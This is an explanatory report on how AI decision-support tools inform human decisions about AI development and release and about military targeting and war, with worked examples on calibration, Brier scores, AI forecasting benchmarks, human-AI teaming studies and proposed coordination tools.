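# AI decision support for human decisions about AI development and armed conflict

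## What AI decision support is and which decisions it serves

An AI decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision but leaves the decision to a person. It may search satellite images for vehicles, estimate the chance that a rival will break an agreement, or rank several plans. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, sort these tools' tasks into describing a situation, predicting how it may develop and recommending an action, and note that a single tool may do one or several of these. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, caution that the word "support" assumes too much, because a tool can also weaken its user's judgement. The term is still used, and it describes the tool's purpose, whether or not the tool achieves it.

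This report covers decisions about AI development and armed conflict. People who run or regulate AI companies decide whether to start, pause or stop training a powerful model, whether to release a model, and whether to sign an agreement about AI and then keep it. Political leaders and military officers decide which targets to nominate and strike, which of several proposed military plans (called courses of action) to follow, whether to resort to force, and whether to use nuclear weapons. Armed forces already use decision support for some of this work, and the US military's Project Maven is a widely discussed example. For AI development, Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) offers early sketches of tools that could prepare briefings, produce forecasts on request, and check compliance with agreements without exposing the parties' secrets.

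### The stages of a decision

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the functions that a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. For the decisions considered here, it helps to split the second and third classes, which gives six stages: collect, interpret, forecast, generate options, choose, and carry out. Forecasting is separate from interpreting because a forecast concerns events that have not happened yet, so nobody can check it on the spot as they might check an interpretation of a photograph. Generating options is separate from choosing because the person who chooses is often not the person or machine that drew up the options. Armed forces commonly use a coarser cycle (observe, orient, decide, act) that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised.

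Two invented cases illustrate the stages. In the first, an AI company has finished training a model and its board must decide whether to release it. A tool collects the transcripts of 4,000 safety tests, along with reports of how customers misused earlier models. It interprets the transcripts and flags twelve in which the model gave real help with a cyberattack. It forecasts a 0.4% chance of serious misuse in the first year. It generates three options (a full release, a release to vetted customers, a delay of three months) and ranks the full release first. The board chooses the full release, and engineers carry it out by opening access.

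In the second case, a brigade headquarters is looking for the source of nightly rocket fire. The tool collects drone video and intercepted calls and marks a warehouse as the rocket store with 87% confidence. It forecasts that the rockets will be gone by dawn and that a strike during the night would kill one civilian on average. It then generates a list of three options by pairing the available aircraft with suitable bombs. The commander chooses the top option, and an aircrew carries out the strike.

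People took both decisions, but by the time they did so little remained open. A simple model makes this clearer. Someone who wants the best expected result will compare the options by their expected value:

EV(a) = Σ p(s | a) × u(s)

Here a is an option, s is a possible outcome, p(s | a) is the probability of s if the person picks a, and u(s) measures how good or bad s would be. A tool that covers the first four stages supplies the options, the outcomes and all the probabilities, so the person supplies only u. When most people would value the outcomes in roughly the same way, the tool's probabilities determine the answer.

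Suppose the commander would destroy the rocket store if the strike were expected to kill one civilian, but not if it were expected to kill ten. If families sleep in the warehouse basement, where sensors can't detect them, the true figure may be ten, and she approves a strike that she should refuse by her own standards. The board is in a similar position if company policy permits release whenever the chance of serious misuse is below 1%. It would approve the release if the forecast were 0.4% and reject it if the forecast were 1.5%.

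Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these tools "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In their example, an analyst picks a target from a ranked list and asks the system for strike options, then asks again when the target prepares to move. The only munition still within reach has a larger blast radius, so an officer, a commander and a military lawyer weigh the extra danger to civilians against the risk that the target escapes. Several people exercise judgement, but all of them work from the system's estimates. The early stages also involve most of the work. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform some 85 to 90% of targeting, so a tool that takes over intelligence work takes over much of the process, even if the final approval stays the same.

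How much the earlier stages determine the person's choice depends on what other information the person has. The commander could send an observer to the warehouse, and the board could ask a second team to read a sample of the transcripts that the tool did not flag. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a tool can also give a planner more options than the staff would have found, and can free people from reviewing raw material so that they have time to think about the larger question. Whether people use the time that way is an empirical question.

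### Delegation and autonomous weapons

A decision is delegated when a system's output takes effect without a person deciding on the individual case. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a well-known scale of the ways people and computers can share a task, and PetroWiki, an online encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, gives a revised version with eight steps. At the fifth step, the computer chooses an action and performs it if the human approves. At the sixth, it performs the action unless the human disapproves. The fifth step is still decision support, but the sixth is delegation because the computer acts even if the human doesn't respond. At that step, a bomb would fall even if the commander had left the room. The board of an AI company would also be delegating if it let software open access to any model whose forecast came in under 1%, even though people had written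 the rule.

People who use an autonomous weapon delegate the use of force to it. Blanchard and Bruun define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. People still make a general decision in advance, for instance about the types of target, and the weapon applies that decision to particular objects. An autonomous weapon need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. It operates only during the execution of an attack, whereas decision support can also help people set goals, find targets and assess the damage afterwards. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it, but the same mistake in a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

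Public debate has concentrated on the weapons. Stewart and Hinds (2023) observed in *Algorithms of war*, on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law and policy blog, that systems which support human decisions had received less attention. The same equipment can support a human decision or act without one. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the setting, the rules of engagement and the command arrangements may determine what a system is more than its intrinsic properties do. An inventory of a force's equipment would therefore not show how much the force delegates, because that depends on how its units use the equipment.

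### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of human control usually use three labels, which Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied to robotic weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop acts without any human input or interaction.

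The labels describe where a person stands in the process and whether the process can continue without that person, but not what the person adds. Every decision-support system, used as such, has a human in the loop by definition, so the label applies equally to a commander who spends two hours questioning an intelligence officer and to one who approves twenty recommendations in ten minutes. Human Rights Watch faced the same problem with weapons and counted some on-the-loop systems as fully autonomous because it judged the supervision too limited to matter. Institutions also define the categories differently. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the US Defense Department's directive on the subject uses "autonomous weapon system" both for weapons without human involvement and for weapons that a human supervises.

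Decisions to use force also seldom involve a single loop. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe networks in which several systems and many people contribute to one use of force, and they find that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement. An officer may be in the loop for the strike but have had no part in deciding which phone records made the target look suspicious.

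A better test is whether this person would probably have noticed a wrong recommendation and could have stopped it. The rate at which people refuse recommendations doesn't measure this well, because a careful reviewer of a very accurate tool would approve almost everything, and so would someone who had stopped reading. Telling the two apart requires cases in which the tool is known to be wrong. Researchers use such cases to study automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice when it is wrong or to miss a problem because the system raised no alert.

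### The decisions compared

The decisions differ in ways that affect how useful a tool can be and how people could test its usefulness. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Decision | Reversibility | Time available | Feedback | Similar past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, pause or stop training | High: a paused run can resume from a saved copy | Days to months | Partial | Many training runs, far fewer pauses for safety |
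| Release or withhold a model | Withholding: high. Release: partial for a hosted model, almost none once others hold copies | Weeks to months | Misuse may surface late or never | Many releases, but new models have new abilities |
| Sign or keep an agreement on AI | Withdrawal is possible, but a party cannot recover secrets or a lost lead | Months to sign, less to answer a suspected breach | Slow, since a breach may stay hidden | Few, apart from analogies with arms control |
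| Nominate and strike a target | Nomination: high. Strike: none | Minutes to weeks | Quick on physical damage, poor on who died | Many |
| Choose a course of action | Partial, until forces commit themselves | Hours to days | Days to weeks | Many exercises, fewer real battles |
| Resort to force | Low | Hours to months | Years, and open to dispute | Few that closely resemble each other |
| Use nuclear weapons | None | Minutes under apparent attack, otherwise longer | Too late to correct the decision | Two wartime bombings, both in 1945 |

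The last two columns matter most for judging a tool. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and checking it takes many comparable cases with known outcomes. The board's 0.4% forecast would be hard to check this way. Even if no release had led to serious misuse, a company would need about 300 comparable and independent releases to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1% (0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05). No company has such a record, and each new model makes the earlier releases less comparable. Vehicle recognition in drone video is easier to check, because developers can test a tool on thousands of images in an afternoon.

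Feedback is also limited to the option taken. If the board withholds the model, nobody learns whether releasing it would have been harmless. Similarly, if a government decides against war, nobody learns how the war would have gone.

A single decision can also depend on forecasts of very different quality. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, which lack accurate models and directly observed data. A tool may therefore estimate a bomb's blast radius well and the enemy's response to the strike badly, but display both estimates in the same way. CSET adds that combat data are scarce and that no system can remove all uncertainty about questions such as what the enemy will do.

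Waiting can have irreversible consequences. If the commander waits, the rockets may leave the warehouse and kill people the next evening. If the company pauses training, it loses time and money, and perhaps its lead over competitors, but it can normally resume the run where it left off. Delay is less harmful in most decisions about AI development than in most decisions about targets, though a company that fears a rival's release may disagree.

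These differences limit how far evidence from one row applies to another. A good record in finding targets is little evidence of good advice on going to war, and a good record in either is little evidence of good advice on releasing an AI model. Evidence is scarcest for decisions at the top of the military hierarchy. Nadibaidze and colleagues found that, as of September 2024, most reported uses of AI in decisions on the use of force were at the tactical and operational levels, and few details were available about strategic uses.

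### Human arbiters and opaque systems

A human arbiter is a person who has the authority, information and time to accept, change or refuse a recommendation. Many people who formally approve decisions lack at least one of these. The commander has the authority, but she has no time to question anything if the rockets leave in four minutes. If the board receives only the tool's summary, it lacks the information, even with weeks to decide.

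Information is hardest to get when the system is opaque, meaning that its user cannot follow or check how it produces its output from its input. Older decision aids were often transparent. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, which an officer could check by hand. Users can seldom do this with systems that extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data. Opacity also depends on the user, since an engineer may be able to examine a system that a commander cannot. Secrecy can make even a simple program opaque to the people who depend on it.

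A person can have good reason to trust an opaque system if it has a record of accuracy, as people trust a thermometer without knowing how it works. Such a record may exist for vehicle recognition, but there is hardly any for nuclear crises or the release of an unprecedented model. In those cases, the person deciding cannot rely on the system's past performance or inspect its reasoning.

Whether AI decision support helps is a separate question from who should decide. The tools help if people who use them judge better than people who do not, or equally well in less time. The question of who should decide arises especially when nobody can inspect the system's reasoning, and includes whether a person should then keep the final decision. Even if a tool forecast misuse better than any of a company's directors, there could be reasons to leave the vote with the board, such as the need for someone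 to answer for the result. Requiring a commander to approve every strike does not by itself improve the choice of strikes.

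## What counts as better judgement, and whether AI improves it

A good decision can have a bad outcome. Suppose the board of the AI company released its model after the best evidence anyone could have gathered showed a 0.4% chance of serious misuse. If serious misuse followed, the board was unlucky. Other companies would be wrong to copy a board that released its model despite good reason to expect a 20% chance of misuse, even if it was lucky and no harm followed. Psychologists use the term "outcome bias" for judging decisions by their results. This bias is hard to avoid with rare decisions, because there may be only one result to judge by.

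It is fairer to judge people by what they knew, or could have found out, when they decided. Good judgement then means estimating probabilities as accurately as the evidence allows and choosing well among the available options, given those probabilities and one's own values. Much of the research on whether AI helps concerns the probabilities, because researchers can eventually check them against events.

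### Accuracy and calibration

Calibration alone does not make forecasts very useful. Suppose ten ceasefires begin in a year and three collapse within a month. Anna gave each a 30% chance of collapse. She is perfectly calibrated, since 30% did collapse, but a government deciding where to send peacekeepers could not use her forecasts to see which ceasefires were in danger. Ben gave 70% to the three that collapsed and 10% to the seven that held. He is less well calibrated, because all of his 70% events happened and none of his 10% events did, but his forecasts are far more useful.

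The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, rewards both qualities. It is the average squared distance between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the stated probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For the ten ceasefires:

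Anna: (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21

Ben: (3 × 0.3² + 7 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.034

The score equals a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for distinguishing cases where the event happened from cases where it didn't, plus the uncertainty in the questions themselves. Anna's 0.21 is 0 − 0 + 0.21, and Ben's 0.034 is 0.034 − 0.21 + 0.21. The uncertainty term (0.3 × 0.7 here) depends only on how often the event happened. Scores from different sets of questions are therefore not directly comparable, which is a problem when researchers compare AI systems with people who answered other questions.

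### When a small change in a forecast reverses a decision

How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit B if all goes well and a loss L if serious harm follows, and that withholding it brings neither. If p is the probability of harm, release has an expected value of (1 − p) × B − p × L. This is positive only if

p < B / (B + L)

With B = 1 and L = 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If an adviser puts p at 1%, release is worth 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, and the board should go ahead. If the adviser puts p at 5%, release is worth 0.95 − 2.50 = −1.55, and the board should not. Many people would call both 1% and 5% "unlikely", so a board that heard only that word could not tell whether p was above or below the threshold.

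The formula also shows what a policy assumes. A rule that permits release whenever the chance of harm is below 1%, like the one in the earlier example, treats the harm as 99 times as bad as the benefit is good. Directors who think the ratio is nearer 500 would need a threshold of 0.2%. An AI tool can estimate p, but the board has to decide L, and debating L may matter more than further forecasting. The model is crude because harms vary in size, and a company can often release to a few customers first and learn from that before it commits itself.

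A board needs a long record of past releases to tell whether p is nearer 1% or 5%. At 95% confidence, n comparable and independent releases without any harm rule out only rates above about 3/n, the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05. This rule gives the earlier figure of 300 clean releases for a 1% rate. Supporting a rate below 2% takes about 150 clean releases, and a company with twenty can rule out only rates above about 15%.

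Twenty clean releases are still some evidence. They would happen 82% of the time if the rate were 1% and 36% of the time if it were 5%, so they favour the lower rate by about 2.3 to 1. If a director began evenly split between the two rates, her average estimate would fall from 3% to 2.2%. This is still above the threshold, so she should vote against release. She would need many more clean releases, or a different kind of evidence such as safety tests of the new model, to change her vote. An adviser's record is limited evidence for the same reason. An adviser who said "1%" before each of the twenty releases would look right whether the rate was 1% or 5%.

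### How well AI systems forecast

AI releases and wars are too rare to provide a track record, so researchers test AI forecasters on other questions. They use superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, as the human standard. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

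The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated by software from time series such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from prediction platforms, and many call for judgement about one-off events. AI systems have been catching up quickly on both. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, had a Brier score of 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the best AI still trailed on market questions in April 2026, with roughly 0.059 against 0.039.

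By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, and 17 submissions ranked above the median forecast in early results on dataset questions.

The test could not distinguish the accuracy of Cassi's system from that of the superforecasters (p = 0.41). The data fit equal accuracy well, but they would also fit a modest difference. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI answers to newer questions. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's market scores, notes that the superforecasters' overall score gives their 57 resolved market questions the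 same weight as their 521 dataset questions.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest, but its objections deserve an answer. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the superforecasters in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and says nobody has checked whether the newer leading models do much the same. The second objection matters more for decisions about AI development and armed conflict, because a system that mostly repeats the market's price can score well only where such a price exists. Thousands of people may bet on a public question, but there is no market price for a company's unreleased model or a government's secret war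 plan.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline. In each season of its tournament, a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, answers some of the same new questions as the leading bots, which cannot see the Pros' answers. In the table, zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. The figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

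| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus found that the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 questions in the spring comparison, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots scored lower than the Pros on yes-or-no (−2.51) and multiple-choice (−5.02) questions and higher on numerical questions (+3.47), though only nine questions were multiple-choice and 21 were numerical. Individual Pros kept more of an advantage than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten outscored every bot in spring, and four of them still did in summer.

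Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup that anyone can enter. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been aboard a particular ship, the Hindustan Times reported. The winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. The cup is weaker evidence than the matches against the Pros, because its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world and its scoring favours whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, which suits software that can update its forecasts day and night.

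Luck also plays a large part in these contests. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that in a tournament of 50 questions, a perfect forecaster would lose to a noticeably noisier one 24% of the time. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared superforecasters with the betting site Polymarket on 16 US Senate races, and was published before Alaska had declared a winner. The superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.086 if one candidate won Alaska and 0.108 if the other did. The difference from that single race is larger than the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025.

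The best AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on public questions that resolve within a few months, but nobody has yet shown that they are clearly better. Equal accuracy is useful because AI forecasts are much cheaper and faster. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one company's AI produces a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars.

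### People forecasting with an AI assistant

A tool that forecasts well does not necessarily make its user forecast well, because the user may ignore good advice or accept bad advice. In a large early trial, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions and let some of them consult an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison group had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. The better assistant raised accuracy by 24 to 28%, a result also cited in *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses. People benefited even when the researchers had instructed the assistant to be overconfident. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the trial did not isolate the reason. The participants may have gained more from the facts and arguments in the conversation than from the assistant's numerical forecasts.

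That trial compared people with and without a good assistant. A harder test is whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses came in decision tasks, while combinations did relatively better at creating content, such as text or images. Combining the two improved on the better one alone when people outperformed the AI at the task, but made the result worse when the AI outperformed people.

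The right comparison depends on whether an institution is willing to delegate the decision to software. If a government will never let software order a strike, it should compare its officers' judgement with and without the tool. The tool can improve their judgement even if they make poor use of some of its advice. If the government is considering delegation, it should also compare officers using the tool with the tool alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of humans and AI tended to do better than people alone, but people who cite their work as proof that decision support fails have usually overlooked this result.

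The experiments in that meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, before the current generation of models. Later tests are smaller, and their results conflict. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) asked people in Berkeley, California, to forecast the outcomes of real Polymarket contracts, some without help and some with one of four language models. On average, the models alone scored 0.055 and people without help scored 0.147, where lower is better. Among the people with a model, the 24 who mostly adopted its answer scored 0.104. Nine who used it to check a guess they had already made scored 0.317, worse than if they had said 50% every time. Another nine, who explored the question with the model and challenged its answers, scored 0.038, close to the market's own 0.035.

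The 42 people with a model scored about 0.136 on average, only slightly better than people without one and far worse than the models alone. This fits the older meta-analysis. The success of the best group is harder to interpret, because Ming sorted people into groups after watching how they worked, and those who worked well may already have been better forecasters. Ming calls the study a pilot. Ming also excluded one participant for a recorded score below zero, which the Brier formula cannot produce, so the data need checking.

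Another way to combine people and AI is to average their separate forecasts. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of forecasting research by the US foreign-policy think tank fp21, describes two studies in which the average of a statistical forecast and an expert's adjusted forecast was more accurate than either alone. But in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) found that combining the best human's predictions about new ventures with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model alone.

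Both results make sense because averaging cancels errors when the forecasters are similarly good and make different mistakes, but a much weaker forecaster drags the average down. Wilson found the same among bots in the summer tournament, where the ten best nearly matched the Pros and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Human forecasts will therefore add less to the average as AI forecasts improve, unless people know something that the AI does not. An officer who has just spoken to an informant may have such knowledge, but a director who has read only the tool's summary probably doesn't.

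Whether human judgement improves on an automated forecast also depends on the setting. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment in retail, in which automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon short, while human adjustments helped when conditions were stable and the horizon long. This contradicts the common assumption that people add most when uncertainty is high, though forecasting grocery demand is not much like making decisions in a crisis.

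### From tournament questions to unprecedented decisions

Most tournament questions ask whether something will happen, but the board needs to know what will happen if it releases the model and what will happen if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that about a year earlier the institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The staff expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

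Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead people about what a decision would cause. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a bad economy that helps the opposition win an election and then continues. A forecaster would be right to say that a bad economy is more likely if the opposition wins, although the opposition's victory does not cause it. Forecasts about AI releases can mislead in the same way. Companies mostly release models that they already believe to be safe, so the low rate of harm after past releases partly reflects which models they chose. That rate would be a poor guide to what happens if a company releases a model that worries its own staff. Researchers at the institute are studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows, which no government can do with a real war.

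The errors that matter most for rare harms also have little effect on tournament scores. If the true chance of harm is 5%, an adviser who says 1% will on average score only 0.0016 (the square of the 0.04 error) worse than one who says 5%. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025 was more than ten times as large. An adviser could therefore rank near the top of a leaderboard while regularly making the mistake that reverses the release decision. Testers could look for this mistake by checking how often events with forecasts below 5% happen, but they would need hundreds of such events.

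A language model's training data often includes the outcomes of past crises and product launches, which limits their use as additional test cases. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know an outcome. The paper treats several published claims that AI had matched superforecasters as doubtful because they relied on questions whose answers were already known. A ministry that tested an AI adviser on the Cuban missile crisis would have the same problem.

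Astral Codex Ten reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Some experts regard these errors as a single correlated mistake, because the questions about AI capabilities all depend on the same trend. Others suspect that starting from historical base rates, which works well elsewhere, fails in this field. Either explanation should worry a board that asks an AI system how dangerous the next model will be. Forethought says more generally that language models are inconsistently calibrated and that base rates help least with some of the most important questions.

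People would not necessarily do better, because human experts have no record on unprecedented decisions either, and their record on ordinary foreign-policy questions is modest. The research that fp21 reviewed found that regional specialists were no better than others at predicting events in their own region and that access to classified information gave forecasters no advantage. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this. The tournaments do justify a limited use of AI forecasts. A board can break its question into smaller ones that resemble tournament questions, such as whether criminals will offer a stolen copy of the model for sale within three months, and give the AI's answers to those more weight than its answer to the whole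 question.

### Whether leaders use forecasts

An accurate forecast improves a decision only if the decision-maker takes it into account. fp21 concludes that policymakers often ignore predictions and that more accurate ones do not necessarily improve policy. It describes an experiment in which forecasters received good advice from an algorithm. Those with national-security experience were more likely to ignore it and ended up less accurate than the non-experts. The people with the most authority over a decision may therefore gain the least from the tool.

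In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the forecasting company Preseen says hedge funds have been the quickest to buy, because they can act fast when they see a chance to make money. Mantic has also worked for the British government. Ministers have less chance than traders to learn when to trust the tool, because a trader soon finds out whether a forecast made money, while a minister may never find out whether one prevented a war. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with Preseen, suggests that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than producing accurate ones.

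A more accurate forecast is not always more useful. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* describes a bakery experiment in which AI support made forecasts of the next day's sales more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. A forecast helps the board only if it could move the estimate across the threshold at which the decision changes. If the directors have agreed on a threshold of 2%, a revision from 0.4% to 0.1% makes no difference, however skilfully it was made, while a revision from 1% to 5% stops the release. Directors who never agreed on a threshold can call 5% a small risk and release the model anyway.

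## Tools for decisions about developing and releasing AI

A good forecast can help a board estimate how likely misuse is. The board also needs to know its options, what its rivals are doing, and whether an agreement with them would hold, but most tools for these purposes exist only as proposals. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue for building such tools to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. They argue that some AI applications would help people foresee dangers and coordinate a response. They also argue that developing an application slightly sooner could mean it arrives before the danger it protects against, and that one organisation can speed up this development without anyone else's consent.

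They thought that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should already make this a focus. Qureshi (2025) drew heavily on their work in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, but wanted only a few hundred people to enter the field for now, because it is immature and some projects could do harm.

### Whether building the tools early would help

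Recent forecasting tournaments support the claim that AI can help people foresee dangers. There is much less evidence that AI helps rivals to coordinate.

Better foresight and coordination also help people with bad aims. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small group take and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to make credible threats. Qureshi replies that few people are malicious, and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or a failure to agree. That may be true of most decisions, but the harm from one group seizing power could outweigh the benefits of improving many others. People without malicious aims could also use better foresight in harmful ways. For example, a company that learned from an accurate forecast that its rival was two months behind might cut its safety testing to stay ahead.

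A simple model helps with the claim about timing. Let G be the number of months by which a protective application would arrive after the danger, with a negative value if it would arrive first. Bringing the application forward by s months reverses the order only if

0 < G ≤ s

If every value of G from −24 to 24 months is equally likely, a three-month speed-up has a 3/48 chance, or about 6%, of reversing the order. In another 44% of cases, the application still arrives late, but people go without it for three fewer months. In the remaining half, it would have come first anyway. A 6% chance of preventing a catastrophe would justify a lot of work, but that chance shrinks as the uncertainty about G grows.

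What also matters is when people start using a tool, which may be long after someone could have built it. In Qureshi's example, the technology behind mRNA vaccines worked in the mid-2000s, but the Covid-19 vaccines did not arrive until late 2020. People could shorten such gaps, though this may take salesmanship and legal work more than programming.

Commercial developers may soon build the same tools that a donor is considering funding. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) acknowledges that market investment or better general models could make a project's contribution negligible, and recommends working on applications that the market neglects. Forecasting no longer seems neglected, since companies already sell it to hedge funds. An AI tool for checking compliance with agreements between AI companies has no comparable market, so a donor's money would probably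 speed up its development more.

Another objection, from people who want AI development to go slower, is that building AI tools speeds up AI in general. Forethought replies that a tool for negotiation is peripheral to AI progress. It might attract investment to AI, but it would also draw talented people away from other AI work, so the net effect is likely to be very small. Tools that automate research could have a larger effect, and for those Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against the better preparation a delay would allow. Qureshi adds that a few projects make little difference next to the billions of dollars already going into AI. They can still matter a great deal in their own field, where one more team is a large addition to the handful of existing projects.

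Qureshi concedes that better forecasting might improve AI systems' ability to plan, which 80,000 Hours regards as dangerous. In the model above, a project that brought the tool forward by three months and the danger forward by a week would still make the tool arrive almost three months earlier relative to the danger. But everyone preparing for the danger in other ways would have a week less. Anyone who thinks a week of general preparation is very valuable should work only on tools that contribute little to AI research.

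One organisation can build a tool without anyone else's agreement. Forethought points out that a single success is enough to speed up a technology, whereas an attempt to delay it fails if anyone goes ahead. But using the tool often depends on other people. An AI inspector is useless until two rivals accept it, and nobody can make a board read a briefing. A group that misjudges a tool can also act alone. If ten groups could each release a dangerous commitment tool, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

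### Tools for one organisation's decision

Forethought published designs for several of these tools in January and February 2026. The board from the earlier example, which has to decide whether to release a new model, could use all the tools described here.

**Deep briefings.** Directors first tell the system what they have to decide and what matters to them. The system then searches the company's email, its documents and public sources. It finds precedents, identifies who would gain or lose from the release, generates options and checks them for weaknesses. The board receives a summary of the best options and the trade-offs between them, with a confidence level for each point. Directors can expand any part, or change an assumption and run the analysis again.

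Forethought expects two main difficulties. First, much of what matters in a real decision, such as a security engineer's unease about the release, is hard to put into words, so the system may never receive it. Second, language models are best at giving standard advice on standard situations and tend to do worse when the answer depends on unusual details, as it is likely to when the decision is about releasing an unprecedented model.

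When a director asks a forecasting system, "Is it safe to release this model?", the system turns this into questions whose answers can later be checked, such as whether, within a year, any government will publicly link the model to an attack costing more than $10 million. For each question, it finds comparable past cases, searches for further evidence and estimates a probability. It then reports the answers in plain language and explains how these questions differ from what the director wanted to know.

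That explanation is essential because a 0.4% chance of an attack that a government publicly links to the model is compatible with a much higher chance of attacks that nobody traces to it. Forethought suggests that the tool could also warn users about subjects on which its record is weak.

In **scenario planning**, the user describes a situation and a possible action. The system fills in the details, identifies the important people and organisations, and simulates events step by step. At each step, language models generate each participant's action, and another model, the "game master", determines what happens as a result. The system runs the scenario hundreds of times and reports how often each outcome occurred, which events most affected the outcome, and what would change if the user acted differently.

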